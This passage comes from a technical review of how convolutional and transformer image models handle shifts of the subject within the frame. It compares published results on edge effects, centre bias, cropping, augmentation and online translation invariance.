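So the 38% does not mean that DINOv2 misclassifies that many photographs after a one-pixel shift. Shifman and Weiss defend the stricter measure because other programs increasingly use these descriptions directly, for instance to search for images, and because a stable label on one task is little evidence of stability on another. That is a fair reason to look beyond labels, but a change of nearest neighbour does not show how far the description moved. If two neighbours are almost equally close, a tiny movement is enough to switch them. It would have been more informative to compare the distance the description moved with the usual distance between photographs.

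A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour 15% of the time. All of those changes came from 38% of the photographs, so about 40% of shifts must have changed the nearest neighbour within that group.

### Classifying a chosen crop

Shifman and Weiss also propose a repair that needs no retraining. It applies the idea of choosing by content to the input image instead of the feature maps. Given an image n pixels wide and a smaller crop size k:

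1. Compute a score for every k-by-k crop, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside it.
2. Discard crops that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
3. Pass the highest-scoring crop that remains to the classifier, and ignore the rest of the image.

If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, each one position over. The highest-scoring crop is usually among them, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. The score does not have to locate the subject. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, and another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that differ from their surroundings.

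This gives a bound for crop shifts, which none of the other repairs has. With n = 224 and k = 140, the crop can take 85 positions in each direction. Shifts of up to one pixel either way bring 87 positions into play, of which 83 are available in every shifted version. If the best of all 87 × 87 crops is one of the 83 × 83 shared ones, every version selects it and the adversary fails. Assuming that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, this happens with probability (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to Δ pixels, the general bound is

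probability that the adversary fails ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

A fixed formula has one best crop in any photograph, so the "equally likely" assumption can only describe a large collection of photographs. The bound doesn't guarantee anything about a particular picture. It could hardly do so, because a chain of one-pixel crop shifts can lead from a cat to a bare wall, and the answer has to change somewhere along the way. The bound also weakens quickly as the shift grows, to 42% at nine pixels. In practice the method did better than the bound. With random scores, DINOv2's nearest-neighbour robustness to one-pixel shifts rose from 62% to 95%, and its label robustness from 93% to 99%.

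The crop leaves the classifier with only 39% of the image's area. DINOv2's accuracy fell modestly, from 84.1% to 82.7%. Shifman and Weiss report larger drops for ConvNeXt, from 78.3% to 73.3% for the small version and from 83.5% to 78.1% for the large one, even though they call the loss negligible for any classifier. A larger crop would reduce accuracy less but give a weaker bound.

If crops can wrap around the image's edges, every whole-pixel cyclic shift gives the same set of crops, so the method becomes fully invariant to these shifts. DINOv2 kept 83.9% accuracy in this version. Neither version handles shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

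### Later work

Much of the later research refines the choice of grid. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) extends it to networks whose output is itself an image. Choosing the larger grid ensures that the sampled map shifts when its input does, but the size of the shift depends on which grid was chosen, so the network has to store the choice and use it when enlarging the map again. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaces the fixed rule of choosing the larger grid with a small trained network. It argues that invariance alone is of little use, since a network that always outputs zero is also invariant. In the figures that Shifman and Weiss collect, learning the rule raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1%, still with full consistency under cyclic shifts.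 *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the learned rule to networks that compute with complex numbers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) attributes the problem to the same cause but builds on a family of weighted sums of pixel values.

Michaeli and Soudry applied the alias-free approach to transformers. They found that polynomial activations reduced accuracy too much there, so they kept GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and accepted a little aliasing. This gave up the exact guarantee of consistency, but their larger model still reached 99.4% consistency under half-pixel cyclic shifts, up from 89.8%, and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

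Transformers also sample the image on a coarse grid, because they cut it into patches at fixed positions. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this as a separate source of aliasing. Its method runs the trained model, without changing it, with the patch grid at several offsets, then aligns the results and averages them. The computation therefore grows with the number of offsets.

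## How recognition changes as the subject nears the edge

Published estimates differ widely on how much accuracy falls when a subject moves much further than one pixel but stays wholly in the frame. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, report that ResNet-50 labels 72.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 5% of photographs with the subject at the boundary. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, moved subjects from the centre into a corner, and the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell by at most six percentage points. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two groups made their test images.

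### Where photographers put their subjects

Fatima and colleagues measured how strongly ImageNet's photographs favour the middle of the frame, using boxes that annotators had drawn around the subjects. Their centre score for a category is the average of

1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|),

where Δx and Δy are the distances from the middle of the box to the middle of the image, as fractions of the image's width and height. Their size score is the average share of the image that the box covers. Most categories had high centre scores, and the average subject filled about half the image. Very few subjects were in the corners.

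The average centre score would be 0.67 even if the middles of the boxes were spread uniformly over the image. ImageNet's centre bias is partly a result of its large subjects, which score highly wherever the photographer puts them. For example, a subject that fills half the image and has the same proportions as the frame takes up 71% of the image's width. In a 224-pixel image, it can move only 33 pixels to either side before part of it leaves the frame, so its centre score cannot fall below 0.85.

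MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects from 80 categories, has a similar bias. Szabó and Horváth mapped the centres and bounding boxes of its objects and found few near the edges. In *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, Wloka and Tsotsos (2020) stacked the outlines of all the objects in MS-COCO's 2017 validation set. Most were just below the middle, and the upper corners were nearly empty.

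Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues used classifiers to look for centre bias in six image datasets (*ImageNet-Hard*, 2023). They resized each photograph to many scales, divided it into a three-by-three grid and cut a 224-pixel crop around the middle of each cell, adding black where the crop extended past the photograph. For each of the nine positions, they counted a photograph as solved if the classifier named it correctly at any scale. The central position did best in all six datasets. The worst position scored about 25 percentage points below the centre on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNets had misclassified, and about 23 points below it on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. On the other datasets, including ImageNet, the gap was only one to five points.

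That small gap is consistent with the high centre scores, because a subject that fills half a photograph is at least partly visible from all nine positions. Once a square photograph is scaled to 134 pixels wide or less, all nine crops contain the whole of it. The test is therefore most sensitive to small subjects surrounded by a lot of other content.

Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, without any change to the network. Taesiri and colleagues warn that, because of the centre bias, a better score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet may show only that a model has learned to zoom in on the centre. They attribute ObjectNet's bias to the long, narrow format of smartphone pictures.

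*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) cites research showing that people tend to look at the centre of an image first, and tests whether CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text, has a similar bias.

### Digits that never touched the border

Szabó and Horváth first tested how a network behaves when its training data contain nothing near the edge. They placed handwritten digits over photographs and trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel, to find and name the digit. Some networks were trained on digits only within the central 30% of the image's width and height, and others were trained on digits only outside the central 70%. Every digit was wholly in the frame and as bright as possible, so the task was easy. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind.

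| Digits in training | Loss at the centre | Loss near the edge | Average increase at the unfamiliar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.00041 | 6.97 | 16,087 times |
| Near the edge | 0.00069 | 0.00042 | 1.9 times |

The loss for each pixel is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Ratios of losses can be misleading when the starting loss is close to zero. A fall in probability from 0.9996 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by about 1,700, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies it by only 6.6. The factor of 16,000 is therefore due in large part to the networks being nearly perfect at the centre.

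Even so, a loss of 6.97 is a serious failure. If the loss is averaged over pixels, as is usual, a network that gave equal probability to the ten digits and the background would have had a lower loss of 2.4.

Szabó and Horváth suspect that zero padding is why central training failed so much worse than edge training. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiments showed that a network can use zero padding to locate the border. In the central training set, everything near the border was background, so the networks could learn to treat the border itself as a sign of background. Networks trained on digits near the edge had to recognise them despite the padding, and this ability evidently carried over to the centre.

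A second experiment supports this explanation. Szabó and Horváth repeated the training with circular padding, which has no zeros to mark the border. Even networks that had seen digits only in the central tenth of the frame had a loss of 0.0017 in the outermost band, less than three times their loss at the centre. These were crop shifts, made by moving the crop window over larger photographs while the digits stayed in the middle, so circular padding had no special advantage.

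Recognition can decline near the edge even when the training digits cover much of the frame. With zero padding, networks trained on digits throughout the central 60% of the frame still did much worse further out. They also did worse in the outermost tenth when the training digits covered the central 80%.

### One hundred photographs at the boundary

Szabó and Horváth tested ordinary classifiers on a hundred photographs, ten from each of ten ImageNet categories, which they shifted cyclically by hand until the subject lay at the boundary. They compared standard networks with two variants, one trained on photographs with random cyclic shifts of up to a quarter of the width and height, and one that used circular padding. Each cell below gives accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, then on the hundred boundary photographs.

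| Network | Standard | Trained on shifted photographs | Circular padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.8% → 7% | 66.4% → 62% | 70.6% → 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% → 5% | 66.8% → 61% | 71.8% → 65% |
| DenseNet121 | 75.1% → 3% | 69.3% → 66% | 74.2% → 68% |

The standard networks sometimes assigned high probabilities to wrong labels. In one example, VGG-16 assigned a probability of 74% to the correct label, junco (a small bird), for the original photograph. After the largest shift, it assigned 0.7% to junco and 99% to ostrich.

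The sample is only 100 photographs, but chance can't explain a drop this large. The 95% confidence interval around 7% is roughly 3% to 14%. The sample is too small to rank the two remedies, since the difference between 62% and 66% is well within the margin of error. The two figures in each cell also come from different photographs. Szabó and Horváth say that the standard networks worked well on the hundred originals, but the table doesn't include that accuracy.

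The main difficulty is that a cyclic shift cuts the scene and rejoins it in the wrong order, leaving a seam inside the picture. Szabó and Horváth reply that smaller shifts also create a seam and hardly affect the classification. But a shift of d pixels puts the seam d pixels from the edge, so larger shifts move it further inwards. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of moving the seam inwards from the effect of moving the subject to the edge.

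Cyclic shifts also make the recovery hard to interpret. Training on shifted photographs exposed the networks to both seams and subjects near the edge, and either could have helped. A network with circular padding already treats opposite edges of a photograph as touching, so a cyclic shift adds no new seam and changes little apart from the subsampling. VGG-16 with circular padding reached 66%, which is close to what the theory of cyclic shifts would predict. This result doesn't show that circular padding helps when a subject is photographed near the edge of the frame, though the digit experiment gives some reason to think it does.

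### The same subject in the centre and in a corner

Fatima and colleagues moved the subject within a complete scene. They cut the subject's box out of each ImageNet photograph and used a program to fill the hole with plausible background. Then they shrank the box to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a 224-pixel image, over either its own background or one from another photograph. The test set has 50 images per category for every combination of size, position and background. The table gives the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, with each figure based on 50,000 images.

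| Width of subject | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

Size affects recognition far more than position here. With the subject on its own background, moving a 56-pixel subject from the center to the corner lowers recognition by 6.1 points, while shrinking a central subject from 112 to 56 pixels lowers it by 27.3. Moving the 112-pixel subject to the corner lowers it by only 1.7 points. This smaller drop may be partly because the larger subject still reaches the middle of the image, and its own center moves only 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 84 for the small subject.

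Other networks were more sensitive to position. ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more accurate convolutional network, fell from 59.6% to 50.1% for the smallest subject on its own background. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images, with parts erased or mixed with other photographs, fell from 49.1% to 38.5%. Its largest drop was 13.3 points, for an 84-pixel subject on a random background.

Fatima and colleagues say that on random backgrounds, position mattered less at 112 pixels than at 56 in all their models. Their detailed results support this only in relative terms. ConvNeXt-Base lost 5.2 points at 56 pixels and 6.5 at 112, but that was a quarter of its accuracy at 56 pixels and a tenth at 112. Its accuracy at 56 pixels was only about 20%, which left little room for it to fall.

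In a variant of the test, Fatima and colleagues put dogs and turtles on backgrounds from categories such as volleyball and gondola, which ConvNeXt-Base could often recognise even with the original object removed. Moving a 112-pixel subject from the centre to the corner reduced ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy from 45.4% to 17.0%, and ResNet-50's from 35.6% to 28.6%. CoAtNet, which combines convolution with the attention used in transformers, did slightly better in the corner. A background that strongly suggests another category can therefore make a subject near the edge much harder to recognise, but the effect varies a lot between networks.

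### Which result to believe

Szabó and Horváth's drop is much larger than Fatima and colleagues', and distance to the border cannot explain the difference. Fatima and colleagues put the subject against two borders at once, so the center of their smallest subject is only 28 pixels from each. When an average-sized ImageNet subject touches one border, its center is about 79 pixels from that border.

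The digit experiment doesn't explain it either, because ImageNet networks do train on subjects near the edge. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (Lee, Yang and Wang, 2020) reports that the random crops used in their training cover between 8% and 100% of the photograph. Many of these crops must put the subject at an edge or cut through it.

Earlier evidence also makes a general collapse unlikely. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted photographs cyclically by up to 50 pixels in each direction, and VGG-16 lost nine points of accuracy on average. An average-sized subject reaches the border after 33 pixels, and about 56% of those shifts go further. If accuracy fell to 7% on each of these larger shifts, the average loss would have been about 37 points. The comparison is rough, because subjects vary in size and Alabau-Bosque and colleagues had retrained the final layers, but it suggests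 that something about the hundred photographs, such as their subjects, their backgrounds or the hand-chosen shifts, made them unusually hard.

Fatima and colleagues' result should carry more weight for ordinary photographs, because their test set is far larger and covers all 1,000 categories, and they compare the same subjects in two places without cutting up the scene. Their images are still artificial, though. The pasted squares have visible edges, and moving the subject to the corner uncovers the invented patch in the middle, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to position. They also tested only one corner, and the uneven padding that Alsallakh and colleagues found in ResNets could affect the top left corner differently from the top right.

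An ImageNet network probably loses a few points of accuracy when a fairly large subject moves to the edge, and about ten when the subject is small. Szabó and Horváth's experiments are better evidence of how a network can fail when its training data leave part of the frame empty.

### Every position in the frame

Testing an object at only two positions doesn't show how recognition changes between them. Lee and colleagues placed each of 200 objects from MS-COCO on a white 224-by-224-pixel image and moved it one pixel at a time to every position where it fitted. This gave 22,500 images per object when the object was 75 pixels wide and 10,000 when it was 125 pixels wide, or 6.5 million images in all.

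The study compared the lists of numbers that a network computes in its last layers when an object is in different positions. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, and did not measure accuracy. With ResNet-50 and the smaller objects, the average similarity was 0.949 when the comparison image had the object in the centre and 0.921 when it had the object in the top left corner. Maps of the similarity also showed a regular grid, as expected from subsampling.

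Zhang's blurring removed most of the grid but did little for long shifts. In ResNet-50, it raised the similarity to the central version from 0.949 to 0.962 and lowered the similarity to the corner version from 0.921 to 0.909. So fixing failures caused by one-pixel shifts does not necessarily help when the subject moves across the frame.

The remaining differences depend on position. A simple classifier given only ResNet-50's output correctly identified whether a small object was on the left or the right 98% of the time, and whether it was at the top or the bottom 89% of the time. Both figures would have been about 50% if the output did not depend on position. A similarity of 0.92 may still leave the label unchanged, so these results don't show that the network would mislabel the object. The white background also removes the competing content that had a large effect in the corner test.

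Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured accuracy across the frame. They pasted 614 objects onto nature photographs that had no prominent objects, using a 21-by-21 grid of positions, which gave 479,184 images. As they increased the training set from about one million to 13 million photographs, accuracy became more even across the grid, and the outer positions gained the most. This evening-out was stronger in the larger of their two networks.

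In the tests by Djolonga and colleagues, the outermost positions don't isolate the effect of location, because the objects there are partly outside the frame. Each object covers 20% of the image, so a square one is about 45% as wide as the image and fits completely at only 121 of the 441 positions. They report similar results after excluding objects that were less than half or less than three quarters visible, but even the stricter rule keeps some objects that are partly cut off.

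*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with the same images, compared two ResNet-50s. One used batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from many images at once during training. The other used group normalisation, which takes its statistics from one image at a time. Relative to its best position, the network with batch normalisation lost more accuracy elsewhere in the frame. The choice of normalisation layer can therefore affect how evenly a network performs across positions, even though it seems unrelated to position.

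### Detectors near the border

Szabó and Horváth also tested Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on MS-COCO scenes, shifting each scene cyclically until a randomly chosen object touched the border. Average precision for bounding boxes fell from 33.6% on the original scenes to 15.6% on the shifted ones. Retraining on shifted scenes raised precision on those scenes to 28.4% but lowered it on the original scenes to 31.7%. The chosen object's position can't account for the entire loss, because a scene usually contains several objects and moving one to the border can cut others in two.

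Wloka and Tsotsos ran a cleaner test of the same detector. They inserted 284 objects into large photographs, in places where each could plausibly appear, and then moved an 800-by-800-pixel crop window around each one. Each object stayed fixed in the scene and fully visible, so only its position in the frame changed.

The effect depended strongly on object size. For objects 40 pixels long, the chance of any detection was lowest at the border and still about 10 to 15 percentage points down as far as 75 pixels into the image, a band that covers about a third of the frame. At the border, the loss was 7 to 10 points for 64-pixel objects and 2 to 3 points for 96-pixel objects, or about 6 in a corner. For 144-pixel objects, the loss was under 2 points even in a corner, though the rate of correct labels there fell by 3 to 5 points. Wloka and Tsotsos explain that much of a large object is unaffected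 by the padding, so the network can rely on that part. Szabó and Horváth likewise found no drop in Mask R-CNN's confidence for objects that filled more than a quarter of the image.

In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) scored detectors on unaltered photographs, separately for each of five nested zones. Each score counts only objects and detections whose centres lie in that zone. The outermost zone covers 36% of the image and the innermost 4%. The table shows average precision for one convolutional detector, GFocal, trained separately for each dataset.

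| Dataset | Outermost | Second | Third | Fourth | Innermost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 everyday categories) | 34.3% | 39.6% | 42.5% | 46.6% | 56.1% |
| MS-COCO | 31.1% | 37.5% | 39.4% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| Safety helmets | 45.9% | 47.9% | 50.3% | 50.6% | 47.8% |

All 13 detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested on MS-COCO scored lowest in the outermost zone and highest in the innermost. GFocal scored 40.1% overall on this dataset, but lower than that in every zone except the innermost. An overall score can therefore hide that a detector performs below it over 96% of the image.

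But scores in the border zone may be low because the objects there are harder to detect, rather than because of the border itself. To check whether size was responsible, Zheng and colleagues compared objects of similar size, and a gap of more than ten points remained. They then cut 14,976 objects out of PASCAL VOC photographs, made them all the same size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. Detection was no longer best in the central cell, and was sometimes worst there. Objects taken from the middle of a photograph remained easier to detect than objects taken from near the border, whichever cell they were in.

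Zheng and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the kind of object and barely on its position. They present this as a challenge to Szabó and Horváth's result on 100 photographs, although Szabó and Horváth tested classifiers rather than detectors. The grid is also too coarse to settle whether position matters. Its cells are 200 pixels wide, so an object in the middle of an outer cell is centred 100 pixels from the border, outside the band where Wloka and Tsotsos found most of the damage. The black background is similar to zero padding, so the network may not be able to detect the border.

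The two results are compatible if most of the difference between zones comes from the objects, and the last few dozen pixels further reduce performance on small ones. Zheng and colleagues name blur and occlusion as possible reasons why border objects are harder, but the datasets don't label either. Another likely reason is that the frame cuts off many border objects in real photographs, since an object centred in the outermost tenth of the image can be whole only if it is less than a fifth of the image wide.

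Training can still make accuracy depend heavily on position. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) describes a detector trained without any objects centred in the left zone of the image. It scored 13.1 points lower there than in the right zone. Like the U-Nets trained only on central digits, it did worse in positions missing from its training data.

Changing the padding did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues switched the last part of GFocal to full convolution, the border rule that Kayhan and van Gemert recommend. Scores became more even across the zones, but only because the innermost zone fell further, from 43.8% to 41.2%, than the outermost, which fell from 31.1% to 30.4%. Evenness is therefore a poor goal on its own, since a detector can improve it by getting worse in the centre.

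### Where edge subjects matter in use

Many cameras have no photographer to center the subject. Wloka and Tsotsos mention aerial traffic monitoring, where wind can shift the view, and fixed cameras that watch for people falling overboard. They also describe a camera on a shopping cart that looks for empty shelves. If the top and bottom shelves are always near the edge of the picture, the system may miss gaps there more often. Wloka and Tsotsos offer these cases as reasons to measure the effect and don't report failures in the field.

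Their measurements can also guide the processing of very large images, such as satellite pictures, which programs often divide into tiles, creating new borders within the scene. Suppose the tiles are 800 pixels wide and the objects 40. For every object to lie inside some tile, at least 75 pixels from its edges, neighbouring tiles must overlap by 190 pixels. A large image then needs about 1.7 times as many tiles as it would without overlap.

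Driving is the example researchers mention most often. Szabó and Horváth point out that an object at the edge of the view may be especially important for avoiding a collision. The traffic light that Alsallakh and colleagues' detector missed is one such failure, although it happened in a road video and not in a moving car. When Islam and colleagues compared border rules on street scenes, the loss near the border without padding was worst for thin objects such as street lamps and posts.

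In these scenes, accuracy fell again in the very middle of the image. Islam and colleagues attribute this to distance, since the middle of an image from a car's camera usually shows the far end of the road, where everything looks small.

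## Whether training can teach a network to ignore position

The U-Nets trained only on central digits failed near the edge, so an obvious remedy is to train a network on subjects all over the frame. Szabó and Horváth did this with shifted photographs and recovered most of the lost accuracy. That leaves open whether such a network has learned to recognize a dog separately on the left, in the middle and on the right, or has learned that position makes no difference. The second would also help it recognize an object that appeared in only one place during training.

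### Known classes and new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, distinguish trained invariance from online invariance. A network with trained invariance recognises new examples of a class at positions where other examples of that class appeared in training. Online invariance is the ability to learn an object at one position and then recognise it at new positions. Suppose a network has been trained on cups at positions all over the frame, and then learns a set of tools that always appear at the left edge. It needs trained invariance to recognise an unfamiliar cup on the right, and online invariance to recognise one of the tools there.

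An ordinary ImageNet test can't separate the two, because the training photographs show every category at a range of positions. Biscione and Bowers use a test that can:

1. Train the network on several classes of object, all at the same position, until it labels at least 95% of the training pictures correctly.
2. Move the same pictures to other positions and measure accuracy again.

Testing on the training pictures at new positions ensures that any drop in accuracy comes from the change of position and not from unfamiliar examples. All the classes share one training position, so the network cannot use position to tell them apart. The accuracy of a network without online invariance falls towards chance as the pictures move away from that position.

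### What random cropping supplies

Most image classifiers already train on a kind of shifted photograph. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) describes the usual procedure, a form of data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety. The program picks a random share of the photograph's area and a random shape, cuts a crop of that size and shape from a random place, and resizes it to the network's input size.

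The crop has to lie inside the photograph, which limits where the subject can go. Suppose a subject sits in the exact middle of a square photograph and fills a share w of its width. A square crop that contains the whole subject, with the subject touching one edge, can be at most (1 + w)/2 as wide as the photograph. After resizing, the subject then fills at least 2w/(1 + w) of the frame's width. That is 83% for an average ImageNet subject, with w = 0.71, and 33% for a small one, with w = 0.2. So cropping brings a centred subject to the edge only by enlarging it. Small subjects in corners, which Fatima and colleagues found especially hard for classifiers, remain as rare as they were in the original photographs.

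Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ImageNet with different parts of the procedure:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size | 63.5% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Fixed-size crop from a random place | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then a central crop | 69.1% |
| Crop of random size from a random place | 70.1% |

Training with shifts alone recovered about 86% of the accuracy gain from the full augmentation procedure. Bouchacourt and colleagues point out that this is odd if convolution already handles shifts. But shifting the crop also changes what the picture contains, which makes the training set harder to memorise, so we can't infer from the accuracy gain how much invariance the network learned.

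They also measured invariance more directly, using the score (b − d)/b, where d is the distance between a network's descriptions of an image and its shifted copy, and b is the usual distance between descriptions of unrelated images. The score is 1 when the shift doesn't change the description. Training raised the score for shifts considerably, even without random cropping, and cropping added only a little more. They conclude that invariance comes mainly from the photographs themselves. But they scored only ImageNet photographs, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of images.

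### Invariance for familiar photographs

Azulay and Weiss argue that a network's learned invariance fails on images unlike those it was trained on. Training rewards a network only for labelling the training photographs correctly. If those photographs cover a narrow range of positions and sizes, the network can label them correctly by being invariant over that range only.

Marking the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" category by hand showed how narrow the range of positions and sizes is. Both the position of the eyes and the distance between them clustered, because nearly all the photographs are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. The network therefore sees few distant terriers during training.

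They then gave each of 1,000 test photographs a typicality score, its average similarity to the ten most similar training photographs as measured by ResNet50's internal description. A one-pixel crop shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Three different networks showed this pattern, as did Zhang's blurred networks, with a failure rate of up to 20% for atypical photographs.

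Atypical photographs are also harder to classify, so their labels may change simply because the network had low confidence in them. Azulay and Weiss partly checked this and found that one network's confidence predicted how often other networks changed their labels, but apparently less well than typicality did. This doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Their further experiment on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it changed the training instead of sorting the test images. They trained one ResNet50 on unaltered pictures, another on pictures shrunk and shifted on a black background, and a third on enlarged and cropped pictures. Each kind of augmentation reduced label changes mainly for images made in the same way, and they found no sign that any network had learned a general rule about shifts.

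### Searching for the worst shift

While random augmentation trains a network on average cases, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues searched for the worst ones in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They measured worst-case accuracy on 299-pixel ImageNet photographs over all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations. The shifts were up to 24 pixels and the rotations up to 30 degrees either way, with black filling the gaps left in the image.

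The usual way to attack a network is to follow the slope of its loss towards larger errors. Here that method left accuracy at 63%, whereas an exhaustive search lowered it to 31%. The loss varies so irregularly with angle and position that following its slope tends to lead to a minor peak. Trying ten random combinations of angle and position lowered accuracy to 48%.

The same idea can be used for training. For each photograph, the program tries ten random combinations and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training take about six times as long. The table compares ResNet-50s trained in four ways. The shift-only search covered 25 shifts, spaced 12 pixels apart, so a finer search would probably find more failures.

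| Training | Unaltered photographs | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random crops | 70.8% | 45.2% | 34.2% | 16.5% |
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 45.7% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Training on the worst of ten combinations of rotation and shift recovered 21 points of accuracy against the combined search. When the network also took a majority vote over several randomly altered copies of each test image, accuracy rose to 56%. Almost all of the improvement was against rotation. Against shifts alone, the method gained less than one point over standard training, while ordinary random cropping had already gained 15. One likely reason is that rotations did more damage, so the worst of the ten combinations was usually one with a bad angle.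 The experiment doesn't show how much training on the worst of ten shifts, without rotation, would achieve.

The third row fits Azulay and Weiss's account well. The network in that row labelled 68.6% of randomly shifted and rotated photographs correctly, but only 66.0% of untouched ones. Nearly every training image had been tilted and had black corners, so an upright photograph without them was unfamiliar.

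Shifting a photograph lowers a classifier's accuracy even when none of the photograph is cut off. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black margin around each photograph, so that nothing left the frame. The accuracy of a standard network trained on such images fell from 73.6% to 28.0% under the worst shift.

### From one position to the whole frame

Biscione and Bowers tested online invariance, which none of the experiments above did. They used pictures 50 pixels wide on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained each network with all the pictures at the middle of the left edge, then tested it over the whole canvas. Their five sets of pictures, which included digits, clothing, Japanese characters and rendered 3D objects, had ten classes each.

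Without earlier training, VGG16 and the older AlexNet scored at chance on all five sets. This is expected, because both have final layers with separate weights for each position. Adding global average pooling raised VGG16's accuracy to about 98%. ResNet-50 includes this pooling by default but still did badly, and its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern. Biscione and Bowers suspect that its strides are the cause, but VGG16 also halves its maps five times, so the difference between the two networks remains unexplained. Of the unmodified networks, only DenseNet-121 did well on most sets.

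Pretraining a network means training it on one task and then continuing from those weights on another. When Biscione and Bowers started from ImageNet weights, every network did better on every set. In a further test, VGG16 learned 26 handwritten letters at one position. It recognised 84% of them across the canvas with ImageNet pretraining and about 5% without it, where guessing would give 3.8%. Handwritten letters look very different from ImageNet photographs, so the network had carried over something about position itself.

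A network can learn to ignore position without training on photographs. VGG16, pretrained on letters shown all over the canvas and then trained on digits at one position, recognised 96.8% of the digits across the whole canvas. But pretraining on an easy set often failed to help with a harder one. A network pretrained on ten pictures of objects, shown all over the canvas, did poorly on every other set.

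Biscione and Bowers give evidence that such a network learned enough about position and then lost it. They used a score of the same form as Bouchacourt and colleagues'. The baseline was different objects at the same two positions, so a network that produces similar representations for everything does not score well. The score was usually below 0.2 in untrained networks. After pretraining on shifted pictures, it averaged 0.83 for sets of objects the network had never seen, but it fell again once the network had learned new objects at one position. In the clearest case, networks that had learned the 3D objects everywhere, with at least 95% accuracy, were then trained on the same objects at the left edge only. Their accuracy over the whole canvas dropped to 79.6%. This overwriting of earlier learning by new training is called catastrophic interference.

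Biscione and Bowers also tested whether it is enough for the pretraining pictures to fill the canvas. They divided the canvas into nine areas and assigned two letters to each, so letters appeared everywhere but each letter stayed in one area. The network did not recognise letters outside their own areas, or digits away from the place where it later learned them. In another experiment, 25 letters appeared everywhere and Z appeared only in the upper right quarter. The network never recognised a Z outside that quarter, even though it had seen the other letters there.

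They conclude that a network has to see all the classes shifted over the whole canvas. That seems too strong, because ImageNet pretraining falls far short of that and still transferred to letters. The missing Z also has a simpler explanation. In those training data, a letter on the left was never a Z, so ruling out Z on the left was correct, and a network that ignored position would have discarded useful evidence. When Biscione and Bowers kept *all* the letters out of the upper right quarter, position no longer separated the classes, and the network partly generalised to the empty quarter, with perfect results for E and Z.

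### How people compare

Psychologists measure position on the eye in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb's width at arm's length covers about two degrees. According to *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (Blything, Biscione and colleagues, 2021), earlier experiments with unfamiliar objects gave results ranging from no tolerance for shifts of 4 degrees to almost complete tolerance for shifts of 13 degrees.

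Volunteers learned to sort 24 unfamiliar 3D shapes, each 5 degrees wide, into categories A and B. The shapes came in pairs built from similar parts in different arrangements, so that volunteers could not tell the category from a single part. An eye tracker hid the shape whenever a volunteer looked more than 1.5 degrees from the centre of the screen. The table gives accuracy for test shapes shown for a tenth of a second. Each experiment had ten volunteers, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

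| Where people learned the shapes | Test position, as distance from the trained one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0° | 97% |
| Centre | 3° | 94% |
| Centre | 6° | 90% |
| Centre | 9° | 82% |
| One side | 18°, on the other side | 84% |
| Half the shapes on each side | 0° | 97% |
| Half the shapes on each side | 18°, on the other side | 89% |

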